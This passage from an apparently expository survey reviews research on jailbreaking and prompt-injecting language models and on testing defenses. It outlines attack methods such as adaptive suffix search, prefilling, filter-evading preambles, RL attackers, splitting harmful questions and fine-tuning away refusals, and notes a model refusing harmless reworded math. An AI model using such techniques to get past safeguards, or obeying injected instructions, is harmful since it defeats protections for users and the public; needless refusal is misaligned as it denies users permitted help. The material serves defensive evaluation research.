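That last check is no use for text, because jailbreaks have no perturbation bound and a search can fail even when there is no defense. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues ran ARCA, one of the text attacks that preceded GCG, on a LLaMA chatbot without any refusal training. The attack made the chatbot produce the chosen toxic phrase 61% of the time when its tokens came after the user's question, but only 2% of the time when they came before it. On an image classifier, a 2% success rate would suggest either an excellent defense or a bug, but this chatbot had no defense and the algorithm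 was working as designed.

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the unreliability of attacks on text to the lack of a formula for harm and the need to change whole tokens, both described earlier, and describes the resulting optimization as close to random search. A low attack success rate on text can therefore mean either a strong defense or a weak search, and researchers have no routine way to tell which.

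### A different attack for each model

One response was to design a new attack for each target. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, state the attacker's problem for a harmful request $R$ as

$$\text{find } P \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), R) = \text{yes}.$$

The judge takes the place of the correct label. The prompt $P$ can be anything, so there is no equivalent of the perturbation bound.

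They wrote a prompt template by hand and reused it for every request to a given model. When they could see the model's next-token probabilities, they added a suffix and improved it by random search, sometimes starting from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. Anthropic's service did not provide those probabilities but allowed prefilling, so they used that for most Claude models.

On 50 requests from AdvBench, this approach reached a 100% attack success rate against every model in their main results, including Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best earlier rates had been 30% on the middle-sized Llama 2 and 61% on R2D2, the model that HarmBench's developers had trained against GCG. (Those earlier figures came from other sets of requests and sometimes from other judges.)

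The ingredient that made an attack succeed differed from model to model. The template alone broke GPT-3.5, while R2D2 was most sensitive to a template containing an example of the unwanted behavior. An attack transferred from GPT-4 Turbo broke Claude 3 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that no single method works across all models. If they are right, language models cannot have a direct equivalent of AutoAttack, because the results of a standard attack would partly reflect how well it suited each model.

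### The Purple Problem

A jailbreak can succeed because the developer's definition of harm has a gap, or because the model fails to follow a good rule. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) separated these causes by choosing a rule with no gaps, which is that the model must never output the word "purple". A program can check this without error, so every failure is a failure to enforce the rule.

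Researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", and fine-tuned three small open models to answer without it. On ordinary test questions, models trained with the main method avoided the word 100% of the time. When the researchers used GCG to search for suffixes that would make a reply begin with "Purple", the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

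Next they trained the models on ten of these suffixes. The models then resisted ten new suffixes that GCG had made against the earlier version, again 100% of the time. The protection almost disappeared when Kim and colleagues reran GCG against the newly trained models, so the first test alone would have greatly overstated it. They ran the same tests on three defenses that act on the prompt. The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the word.

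| Defense | Existing suffixes, all three models | New attack, Llama | New attack, Vicuna | New attack, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on suffixes | 100% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 99.6% to 100% | 10.2% | 37.5% | 17.9% |
| Showing examples of refusals | 0% to 100% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 24.2% |

Most of the new attacks were simple. One got past the perplexity filter by putting a harmless story about grocery shopping before the question, which lowered the average perplexity of the whole prompt. Such an opening would not hide the suffix from the windowed filter that Neel Jain's group at Maryland had tested, so Kim and colleagues go too far in claiming that no filter based on perplexity or length could stop this attack.

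Training on suffixes did increase the computation the attack needed. On one model, GCG went from needing a 100-token suffix and 500 steps to a 300-token suffix and 2,300 steps. Llama 2 at first seemed to resist GCG altogether, but the attack worked when the researchers left out the chat formatting during the search, a change unrelated to the strength of the defense.

Kim and colleagues draw a general point about such tests from their definition of success. If $A$ is the attack, $L$ the defended model and $D^*$ the set of forbidden outputs, the defense succeeds at the rate

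$$\Pr_{x \sim A}\left[L(x) \notin D^*\right].$$

A defense has to withstand every attack, so its success rate against any one attack is only an upper limit on its true robustness. The experiments show that the defenses of 2023 had problems besides a vague definition of harm. The experiments used models with seven billion parameters and gave the attacker their weights, so the results may not apply to a large closed model.

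One defense enforced the rule perfectly, whatever the prompt, because it was a program that checked the output and blocked any reply containing "purple". The same approach can block harmful replies only as well as a program can recognize harm.

### People against programs

In the same year, Li and colleagues compared automated attacks with attacks by people over several turns of conversation. Rando and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people still find worse failures than programs do. Many successful jailbreaks rely on role-play, persuasion or a conversation that develops gradually, all of which are hard to express as a loss function. Rando and colleagues also cite the study as evidence against the idea that monitoring or changing a model's internal activations would block every attack at once.

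This was the opposite of what had happened with images, and it made testing more expensive, because a research group can rerun a program on each new defense but has to recruit people again.

### Eight defenses against prompt injection

Prompt injection gives the attacker less control, because the attacker writes only a part of what the model reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini*, Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its own tests, describes the difficulty precisely. The attacker has to write one text $x$ without knowing the user's request $u$ or private data $d$, so it practices on $N$ invented conversations and tries to minimize the share of failures:

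$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[M(u_i, d_i, x) \text{ does not send } d_i \text{ to the attacker}\right].$$

This loss stays at 1 until some text works at least once, so it can't guide the search at first. An attacker who can see or estimate the model's output probabilities can use a smoother loss.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses on 100 cases in which an agent reads an email, a review or similar text containing a hidden instruction. Some instructions were to make a payment or operate a device, and others were to find private information and send it away. They used two agents, one running on Vicuna and the other on a version of Llama 3 trained to use tools.

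They chose an attack for each defense and assumed the attacker had the weights of every model involved. Against detectors, they gave GCG a second goal, getting the text labeled harmless, much as Neel Jain's group had added perplexity to the loss. Against a perplexity filter, they used an algorithm that writes readable text. Against paraphrasing, they adapted the two-step attack that Jain's group had tried. For the other defenses, they ran GCG with the defense switched on.

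All the adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time. A fine-tuned detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks. It flagged 1% of the adaptive attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama 3 agent.

Much of that change must come from optimization itself rather than from knowing the defense. The original attacks were plain instructions, which succeeded in 56% of cases against the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% against the undefended Llama 3 agent. The new attacks added a string optimized for each case, and they succeeded more often against the defended Llama 3 agent than the plain instructions did against the undefended one.

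*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a similar pattern at Google, where many defenses that did well on a static attack set failed after small changes to the attacks. Google therefore now runs adaptive attacks continuously on past, current and future versions of Gemini. The paper also warns against mistaking incompetence for security, since a model that is bad at following instructions will also fail to follow an attacker's. Some of the garbled outputs that Zhan and colleagues counted as failed attacks are probably examples of this.

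### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) is the largest test of this kind. Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They used existing attack ideas rather than inventing a new one, and they argue that these are enough to break a defense if the attacker adapts them to it and uses enough computation.

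"The Attacker Moves Second" describes every attack as a loop with four steps: propose candidate prompts, score them, select the best, and update the method or the pool of candidates before the next round. GCG, for example, uses the gradient to propose token swaps and the loss to score them. The researchers ran this loop with four kinds of attacker.

- **Gradients.** This was GCG itself. They used it on only one of the twelve defenses, because they consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable.
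- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model wrote an attack, saw the defended system's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It had 32 such sessions for each test case, and training adjusted its weights toward whatever had scored well. It could also read the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense.
- **Evolutionary search.** One language model rewrote promising attacks from a pool, and another graded the results from 1 to 10. A plain yes or no would have left the search with no sense of progress. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
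- **People.** More than 500 participants entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions after each attempt, but the organizers did not tell them which defenses were in use.

The twelve defenses also fall into four groups. Three change the prompt: Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds a protective text found by optimization. Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign change the model by training. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that look for attacks.

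The last two defenses, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the data, and treats the data as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the data.

Most of the twelve original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign had reported 2% on AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, and evolutionary search raised the rate to 96%. Attacks on circuit breakers had succeeded an average of 3.8% of the time on Llama 3 and 9.8% on Mistral in the original tests, but reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and gradient-based attacks 96%. Attacks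 on StruQ succeeded in every case.

The Data Sentinel paper reported that the defense missed almost no attacks. An attack using reinforcement learning got past it every time by redefining the user's task so that the model had no reason to forget the key. A search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

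Nasr and colleagues tested the seven defenses that can be added to any model on the same 80 AgentDojo cases. The fixed attack in the table is AgentDojo's standard prompt. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Added defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
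|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate on GPT-5 Mini, both with each defense and with none. Anyone using it to test a new defense on that model would have reported perfect security, even if the defense did nothing. On Gemini, PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

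The attack success rates in the GPT-5 Mini column are lower than those in the paper's main text, which are above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues also write that defenses of this type add no robustness, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They predict, but do not show, that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. This is plausible because the search's results vary a lot from run to run.

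Nasr and colleagues caution that the results are not comparable across defenses. They generally followed each defense's original test, so the benchmarks, models and attack methods differ. They also left out defenses in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted data, because attacks on those must fail on most of the chosen tasks. The twelve are therefore a sample of defenses that try to make a model recognize or resist bad text, and the audit provides little evidence about other designs.

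The reinforcement learning run against Data Sentinel shows how easily a test could end too early. The attacker's scores stayed low at first, then rose sharply after a few attempts had partly worked. If the run had stopped before that rise, its results would have supported the original claim.

People did better than the search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this comparison counts hundreds of people as one attacker, and the search had only one run on each combination. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

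Nasr and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defense spend time trying to break it by hand, and then make it easy for others to try. They also ask companies to tell their human testers how the defenses work, although they did not do this in their own competition.

### Attackers that learn between attempts

In newer benchmarks, a language model generates the attacks during the test. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another as attackers and defenders. (This is Devina Jain, not Neel Jain of the Maryland group.) In each of 21 scenarios, the defender has a task and a rule to follow, such as protecting a password or judging a paper on its merits. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers its earlier attempts and the defender's responses, while the defender starts fresh each round.

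Counting only the first round, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against Opus, 0.0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the test stopped. (The conference abstract by Jain, Hartmann and Li gives a slightly higher range, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

More rounds would help even an attacker that learned nothing. If each round against Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 rounds would be 14%, not far from the actual result. To test whether learning matters, the researchers removed the attacker's memory in three scenarios and kept the limit of 15 attempts. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests with memory and none without it. In another experiment, letting the defender remember the conversation cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%.

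Jain, Hartmann and Li also replayed 62 successful attacks. The attacks worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials, but on the other models in only 11.8%. A static attack set collected from one model would therefore make the next one look much safer than it is. An average over scenarios can also mislead, because models can be weak in different scenarios. In a larger follow-up, Opus gave away the password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In the scenario about judging a paper, Gemini accepted forged reviewer scores in 26 of 60 contests, while GPT-5.4 failed once and Opus never did.

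Most of the original comparisons rest on only five contests per scenario and pair of models, so small differences in the totals, such as the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4, could easily be due to chance. The attackers were also commercial models that may refuse to write some attacks, which is a reason to keep using human attackers as well.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

The early GCG studies automatically checked replies by searching for refusal phrases. This proved too crude, so researchers turned to judge models. HarmBench trained a version of Llama 2 to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. According to Kim and colleagues, JailbreakBench took its definition of harm from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. A judge model reads the whole reply, so it can recognize a harmful answer that includes an apology, but its errors can be harder to predict.

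Kim and colleagues used the HarmBench judge to filter Llama 2's answers to a standard reading-comprehension test. It rejected 64.3% of the answers as harmful, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. The judge is designed for replies to harmful requests, not answers to ordinary reading questions, so its error rate on actual jailbreaks may be much lower. Still, the result suggests that using a benchmark's judge as a safeguard is risky.

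A defense can also get a perfect score by using the benchmark's own judge as a filter. The DecodingTrust benchmark measures toxicity with an automatic service, Perspective API. Kim and colleagues added a filter that blocks everything Perspective API marks as toxic. Measured toxicity fell to zero on all five models they checked, from as high as 92.1%, with no loss on the reading test. By construction, no other defense could do better on that benchmark, even though Perspective API has known failures. Rando and colleagues make the same objection to defenses whose filter resembles the judge, since the filter and the judge will miss the same harmful replies.

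Graded scores are meant to capture differences between replies that a yes-or-no judgment misses. Rando and colleagues cite StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, which criticizes many judges for counting any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. StrongREJECT uses a graded rubric instead. Andriushchenko and colleagues had GPT-4 grade replies from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. Even so, they found several false positives when they read the replies from Claude 2.1, so their 100% attack success rate for that model is too high.

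An attack algorithm that optimizes a score will also exploit errors in the score. In the attack on StruQ, the reinforcement learner repeated a phrase many times, which made the target model likely to echo it and raised the score without showing anything about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Human checks have limits too, because most people cannot tell whether technical instructions are correct. A harmful-looking answer may also be of no use to an attacker.

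Prompt injection is easier to score, as Zhan and colleagues point out, because a program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action. But in the competition Nasr's group ran, AgentDojo's automatic check was sometimes wrong, and human judges ruled on appeals. Some of the fixed rules in *Adaptive Adversaries* can also count it as a failure when the defender approves code it has already repaired.

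### Small chances and many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a defense stops 99.9% of attempts, each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 9.5%. It rises to $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, in a thousand attempts and 99.3% in five thousand. People rarely make a thousand attempts by hand, but a program can do so easily unless the service limits or bans it.

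Attackers who learn from failure do better than the formula predicts, as the experiment with the attacker's memory showed. The formula can also overestimate success when the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on one request in a hundred and never on the other ninety-nine. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but even a thousand attempts at every request would succeed on only one request in a hundred.

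Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, then a model that never produces anything harmful will appear to fail on 46% of requests in a test that counts a request as broken when any of 20 replies is marked harmful.

A small test cannot rule out a low success rate. If an attack fails in all 100 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success, and the result would apply only to that attack.

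## Whether a malicious user fits the old adversary

Researchers testing defenses for image classifiers usually assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and changes it too slightly for a person to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make such a change, and found none.

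One of the most common examples in the literature was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can hide the license plate behind fake mud, and neither the driver nor the vandal needs the change to be invisible.

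Real attackers work under looser limits. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade software that detects copyrighted video, but the viewers don't mind a cropped picture or a strange border. A spammer writes a message from scratch and only has to keep the advertisement in it. Someone unlocking a stolen phone can show the camera anything. Well over fifty papers on image defenses had used roughly the same stricter rules, in which the attacker was given a random picture and could change it only slightly.

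Robustness within the bound did not carry over to attacks outside it. No one had yet broken Mądry's network for handwritten digits within the bound, but its accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer and colleagues changed the background freely and left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also made the network misclassify digits, after a median of six tries and without access to the weights.

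Adversarial training can help an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until the network misclassifies one, because it makes the network misclassify more of them.

### The two adversaries side by side

A malicious user who wants help with a crime resembles the spammer more than the usual image attacker. The user can write the whole prompt from scratch. Carlini and colleagues note that such an attack doesn't need to be stealthy, since there is no innocent person in the conversation to deceive.

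| | Attacker on an image classifier | Malicious user of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Whoever relies on the label | Usually people outside the conversation, if the user acts on the answer |
| What the attacker may change | Each color value of a given picture, by up to 8/255 | The whole conversation, and the weights too if they are public |
| Success | Any wrong label | A forbidden answer that helps the user do harm |
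| Access | Usually every weight | Usually only the replies, or every weight of an open model |
| Attempts | As many as the attack needs | As many as the service allows, or unlimited on an open model |

Tests often give the attacker more access than an ordinary user has. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels: the weights and gradients, the model's scores for every possible token, and the generated text alone. Someone typing into a commercial chatbot normally gets only the text.

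### Whether the problem is the same

Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers had studied for a decade. They mainly argue that tests must show a defense can withstand the strongest attacker who knows how it works, whatever the kind of input or the size of the change. They acknowledge one difference, that people regularly invent jailbreaks by hand, which researchers had thought infeasible for adversarial examples.

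Rando and colleagues put more weight on the differences, although Carlini and Tramèr worked on both papers. One difference lies in what counts as correct behavior. Let $y(x)$ be the correct label of a picture $x$. A robust classifier $f$ satisfies

$$f(x+\delta) = y(x) \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

For a language model $M$ and a set $H$ of harmful answers, the corresponding condition is

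$$M(P) \notin H \quad \text{for every prompt } P.$$

The condition for images needs a limit on changes because the right answer depends on the picture, and enough changes would turn a picture of a cat into a picture of guacamole. For jailbreaks, the set $H$ of harmful answers is the same for every prompt, so rewriting a prompt never turns a harmful answer into a correct one. The jailbreak condition therefore gives no basis for choosing a limit.

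Researchers already knew that the perturbation bound did not describe real attackers. Rando and colleagues call robustness within it necessary but not sufficient for security. A classifier that fails on tiny changes is also insecure against an attacker who may make larger ones, but a classifier that withstands tiny changes may still fail to recognize a road sign lying on the ground. The bound was useful because it let researchers compare defenses on the same scale.

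Without a limit, it is also unclear which successes should count. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the reply belongs to $H$, but the user has learned nothing from it.

Some researchers argue instead that a ban without exceptions should be easier to enforce. A classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, so it has to classify each picture correctly. A language model could never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, including as answers to a series of harmless questions. This makes it hard to define what the model must never write, or to check that it never does.

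The Purple Problem offers some support to both sides. Training could not enforce even a simple ban on the word "purple" under attack, but a program that checked the output could. Judges make too many mistakes to enforce a ban on harmful output as reliably, and they see only one reply at a time.

### Whether the answer is any good

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label changes, but a jailbreak does harm only if the user does something with the answer, so the quality of the answer matters. To measure that quality, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions with known answers. This avoided the need for expertise to check whether instructions for a weapon would work, and the comparison no longer depended on finding a version of the model that never refuses dangerous requests.

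The questions were multiple-choice biology and mathematics problems. For some tests, the researchers told the model in its standing instructions to refuse the topic, and for others they fine-tuned it to refuse. They also reworded school mathematics so that it triggered a model's existing safety training, for example by asking for the sum of one bomb and one bomb. Then they ran eight jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the jailbroken answers, $A_{\text{jail}}$, with the accuracy of the original model, $A_{\text{base}}$:

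$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}.$$

$A_{\text{jail}}$ covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters originally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems. When PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request, got past the refusals, the tax was as high as 91%, leaving an accuracy of about 8%. On one reworded problem, a jailbroken model explained its reasoning in detail but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

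Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. One was many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of the model answering forbidden questions, but it got an answer to the biology questions less than 20% of the time. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax. The tax did not fall with model size or rise with problem difficulty.

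Ranking attacks by success rate can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly. An attack that gets an answer 95% of the time, with a tax of 90%, yields correct answers to 8.6% of questions. An attack that gets an answer 20% of the time, with no tax, yields correct answers to 18%. The second attack would look far weaker in most published tables. The first would also give the user many wrong answers that a non-expert might not recognize.

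The largest losses occurred in models that the researchers had trained to refuse harmless topics. The most realistic test used Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused 92.8% of the reworded problems because of Anthropic's training. PAIR and a related attack obtained answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%, a real loss that still left most of the model's ability intact. Earlier evidence was also mixed. According to Nikolić and colleagues, StrongREJECT had found that jailbreaks reduce performance, while AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, had found little reduction with the one jailbreak it tested.

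### Whether the answer was available anyway

Even a correct answer adds little danger if the user could have found it with a search engine. The added danger is called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it for models with public weights, comparing them with the technology that people already had. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

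1. Specify the threat model.
2. Analyze the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyze the defenses that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Analyze how difficult it would be to defend against that risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that research at the time was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk. They also found that some disagreements arose because studies had covered different steps under different assumptions. The question of marginal risk did not arise in research on image classifiers, because an attacker who wants a particular classifier to give a wrong label has no reason to look for one elsewhere.

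Jailbreak benchmarks had mostly left it out as well. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that web searches and unrestricted open models were enough to solve most existing test tasks. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, most models they tried, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak template. A high score on such a task is weak evidence of whether a leading model makes a malicious user more dangerous.

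They instead measure uplift, the share of a set of harmful tasks $T$ that an attacker completes with help from a strong, guarded model, minus the share that a weak, unrestricted model completes alone:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T).$$

If a weak model solves 80% of the tasks and a jailbroken strong model solves 85%, the attack success rate is 85% but the uplift is only 5 points. To make a larger uplift possible, Brown and colleagues needed questions that weak models get wrong and guarded models refuse. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing biology questions into more dangerous ones and began with 4,800 candidates. They kept those on which three strong models agreed, then those that Claude refused, then those that two weaker open models usually got wrong, which left fifty biology questions.

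### Splitting a harmful project

A malicious user also doesn't have to ask for harmful information. In January 2025 a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel, and one person died. Brown and colleagues cite press reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A model could reasonably answer at least some of those questions for a stranger.

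Brown and colleagues automated the approach. A weak model breaks a forbidden question into several that look innocent, a strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. They compared two versions of this attack with four jailbreaks on the fifty biology questions, allowing each attack twelve calls to the strong model per question. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the seven models.

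| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Better of two splitting attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting made by far the biggest difference on GPT-5, which had resisted the jailbreaks best. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the innocent-looking questions and almost none of the originals. Brown and colleagues say that splitting helps most against the safest models. The GPT-5 result fits that claim, but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best jailbreak did just as well as splitting.

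The questions are multiple choice, so some correct answers could be guesses. If each question has four choices, as in the set the researchers adapted, guessing alone would get about a quarter right, and the uplift with GPT-5 measured from that rate would be about 25 points instead of 50. GPT-5's scores under the jailbreaks are below the guessing rate because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The answers counted as correct are those on which three models agreed, and no experiment or expert panel confirmed them.

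A harmful project can also be spread over several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observe that many malicious tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but malicious one. A capable model does the hard part, and a weaker model that refuses less often does the rest. In one experiment, the aim was to produce working software with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote secure code without any mention of a flaw, and an open model then edited it to add the flaw.

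With Llama 2 as the open model, the pair succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone. Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus together reached 50%, but Mistral alone reached 24%, so Claude added less. GPT-4 scored the results, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity experts would have been more reliable. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect, given how large the increase was with Llama 2.

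In that experiment, Claude 3 Opus never produced anything malicious, so it satisfied the condition $M(P) \notin H$ on every prompt it received, yet it still contributed to the harm. An image classifier that meets its own condition has defeated every attack the threat model allows, but a language model that refused every harmful request could still be used this way. Brown and colleagues propose tracking each account over time so that a defender can look at its questions together.

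### Open weights

Researchers who studied image classifiers often assumed that the attacker could read the weights but not change them, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can trivially make it inaccurate. A malicious user of an open language model wants to get an answer out of it, and can do so by fine-tuning away the refusals, even if the model gets worse at everything else.

A user who can fine-tune the model does not need GCG. Nikolić and colleagues took Llama models trained to refuse questions about mathematics or biology and fine-tuned them to answer again, and the models kept most of their original accuracy. Because the models had only recently learned to refuse, the result may overstate how well fine-tuning would undo a developer's full safety training.

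Some researchers are trying to build models that stay safe under fine-tuning. Rando and colleagues point out that the attacker in this setting is strictly stronger than the one in the image literature, because the attacker can change the model's weights as well as its input. Testing is also harder, because the evaluator has to search over both, and the space of weights often has about a thousand times as many dimensions as the space of inputs. Attacks that combine both kinds of change have broken many of the proposed defenses.

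### Honest people with the same request

The correct label for a picture of a cat does not depend on who submits it. But a virologist, a student and someone planning an attack may all ask how a virus spreads in exactly the same words, and whether the answer belongs in $H$ then depends on facts that are not in the prompt. This weakens the idea that a ban on harmful output can ignore context, at least outside the clearest cases.

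Removing the knowledge from the model runs into the same difficulty. Rando and colleagues describe the conflict between making a model forget how to build biological weapons and keeping its expertise in biology and virology. Existing test questions are also borderline. Brown and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading dataset on dangerous knowledge. They consider most questions of that kind only adjacent to misuse, so they had to make the questions more dangerous for their own set.

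A defender who refuses every borderline request would stop some attacks but also turn away many honest users. Designers of spam filters face the same tradeoff, and Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email is worse than letting one advertisement through. Kolter suspected that OpenAI had made a similar calculation. In the autumn of 2023, his attacks stopped working on ChatGPT for a while, and the chatbot would begin an answer and then take it back. He guessed, but could not confirm, that the company had added a moderation model and then removed it because it interfered with normal use.

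### Prompt injection is a closer fit

Prompt injection has an innocent victim, the person whose assistant reads the attacker's text. Nasr and colleagues write that jailbreaks usually concern content harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm a particular user, for instance by leaking private data or deleting files.

Gilmer and colleagues described a very similar attack in 2018. In their example, an attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement, and a voice assistant hears it and unlocks the house or buys something. The owner may be in the room, so the sound must not arouse suspicion. They considered this attack realistic only under certain assumptions, for example that the device does not announce what it is about to do. Carlini and colleagues likewise expected that a valid prompt injection might have to meet stricter constraints than a jailbreak.

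Correct behavior also depends on the input, as it does for image classifiers. An agent that sends an email behaves correctly if its user asked for the email and fails if the instruction came from a web page. The tester can compare what the agent did with what the user wanted, much as an image researcher compares a predicted label with the correct one. It hardly matters how useful an answer is or whether it is already online, because the harm happens when the agent acts.

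Prompt injection still fits the older research only in part. It has an innocent victim, and Rando and colleagues agree that the attacker's goal is often clear and measurable. But there is no limit on what the attacker may write, whereas the older research bounded the perturbation. An injected instruction can look like ordinary text or unfold over several steps, and outsiders often cannot see what the agent does between steps.

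### Kolter's view in 2023 and what has changed

Kolter made much the same distinction in his December 2023 talk. He admitted that jailbreaks were "not so much a problem for chatbots", since a user had to work to get a bad answer and could find worse things on the internet. Asked whether chatbots were worth defending against such attacks, given that defenses reduce performance, he answered "probably not".

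He was much more worried about language models inside larger systems that read untrusted text. He compared tokens to code that the model executes, so letting a model read a stranger's text is like running a stranger's program. His example was Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta had released that week. Within hours of its release, his group had found a string that made it label a request for bomb instructions as safe. He called for heavy investment in defenses against prompt injection and found the prospect of agents "genuinely worrisome".

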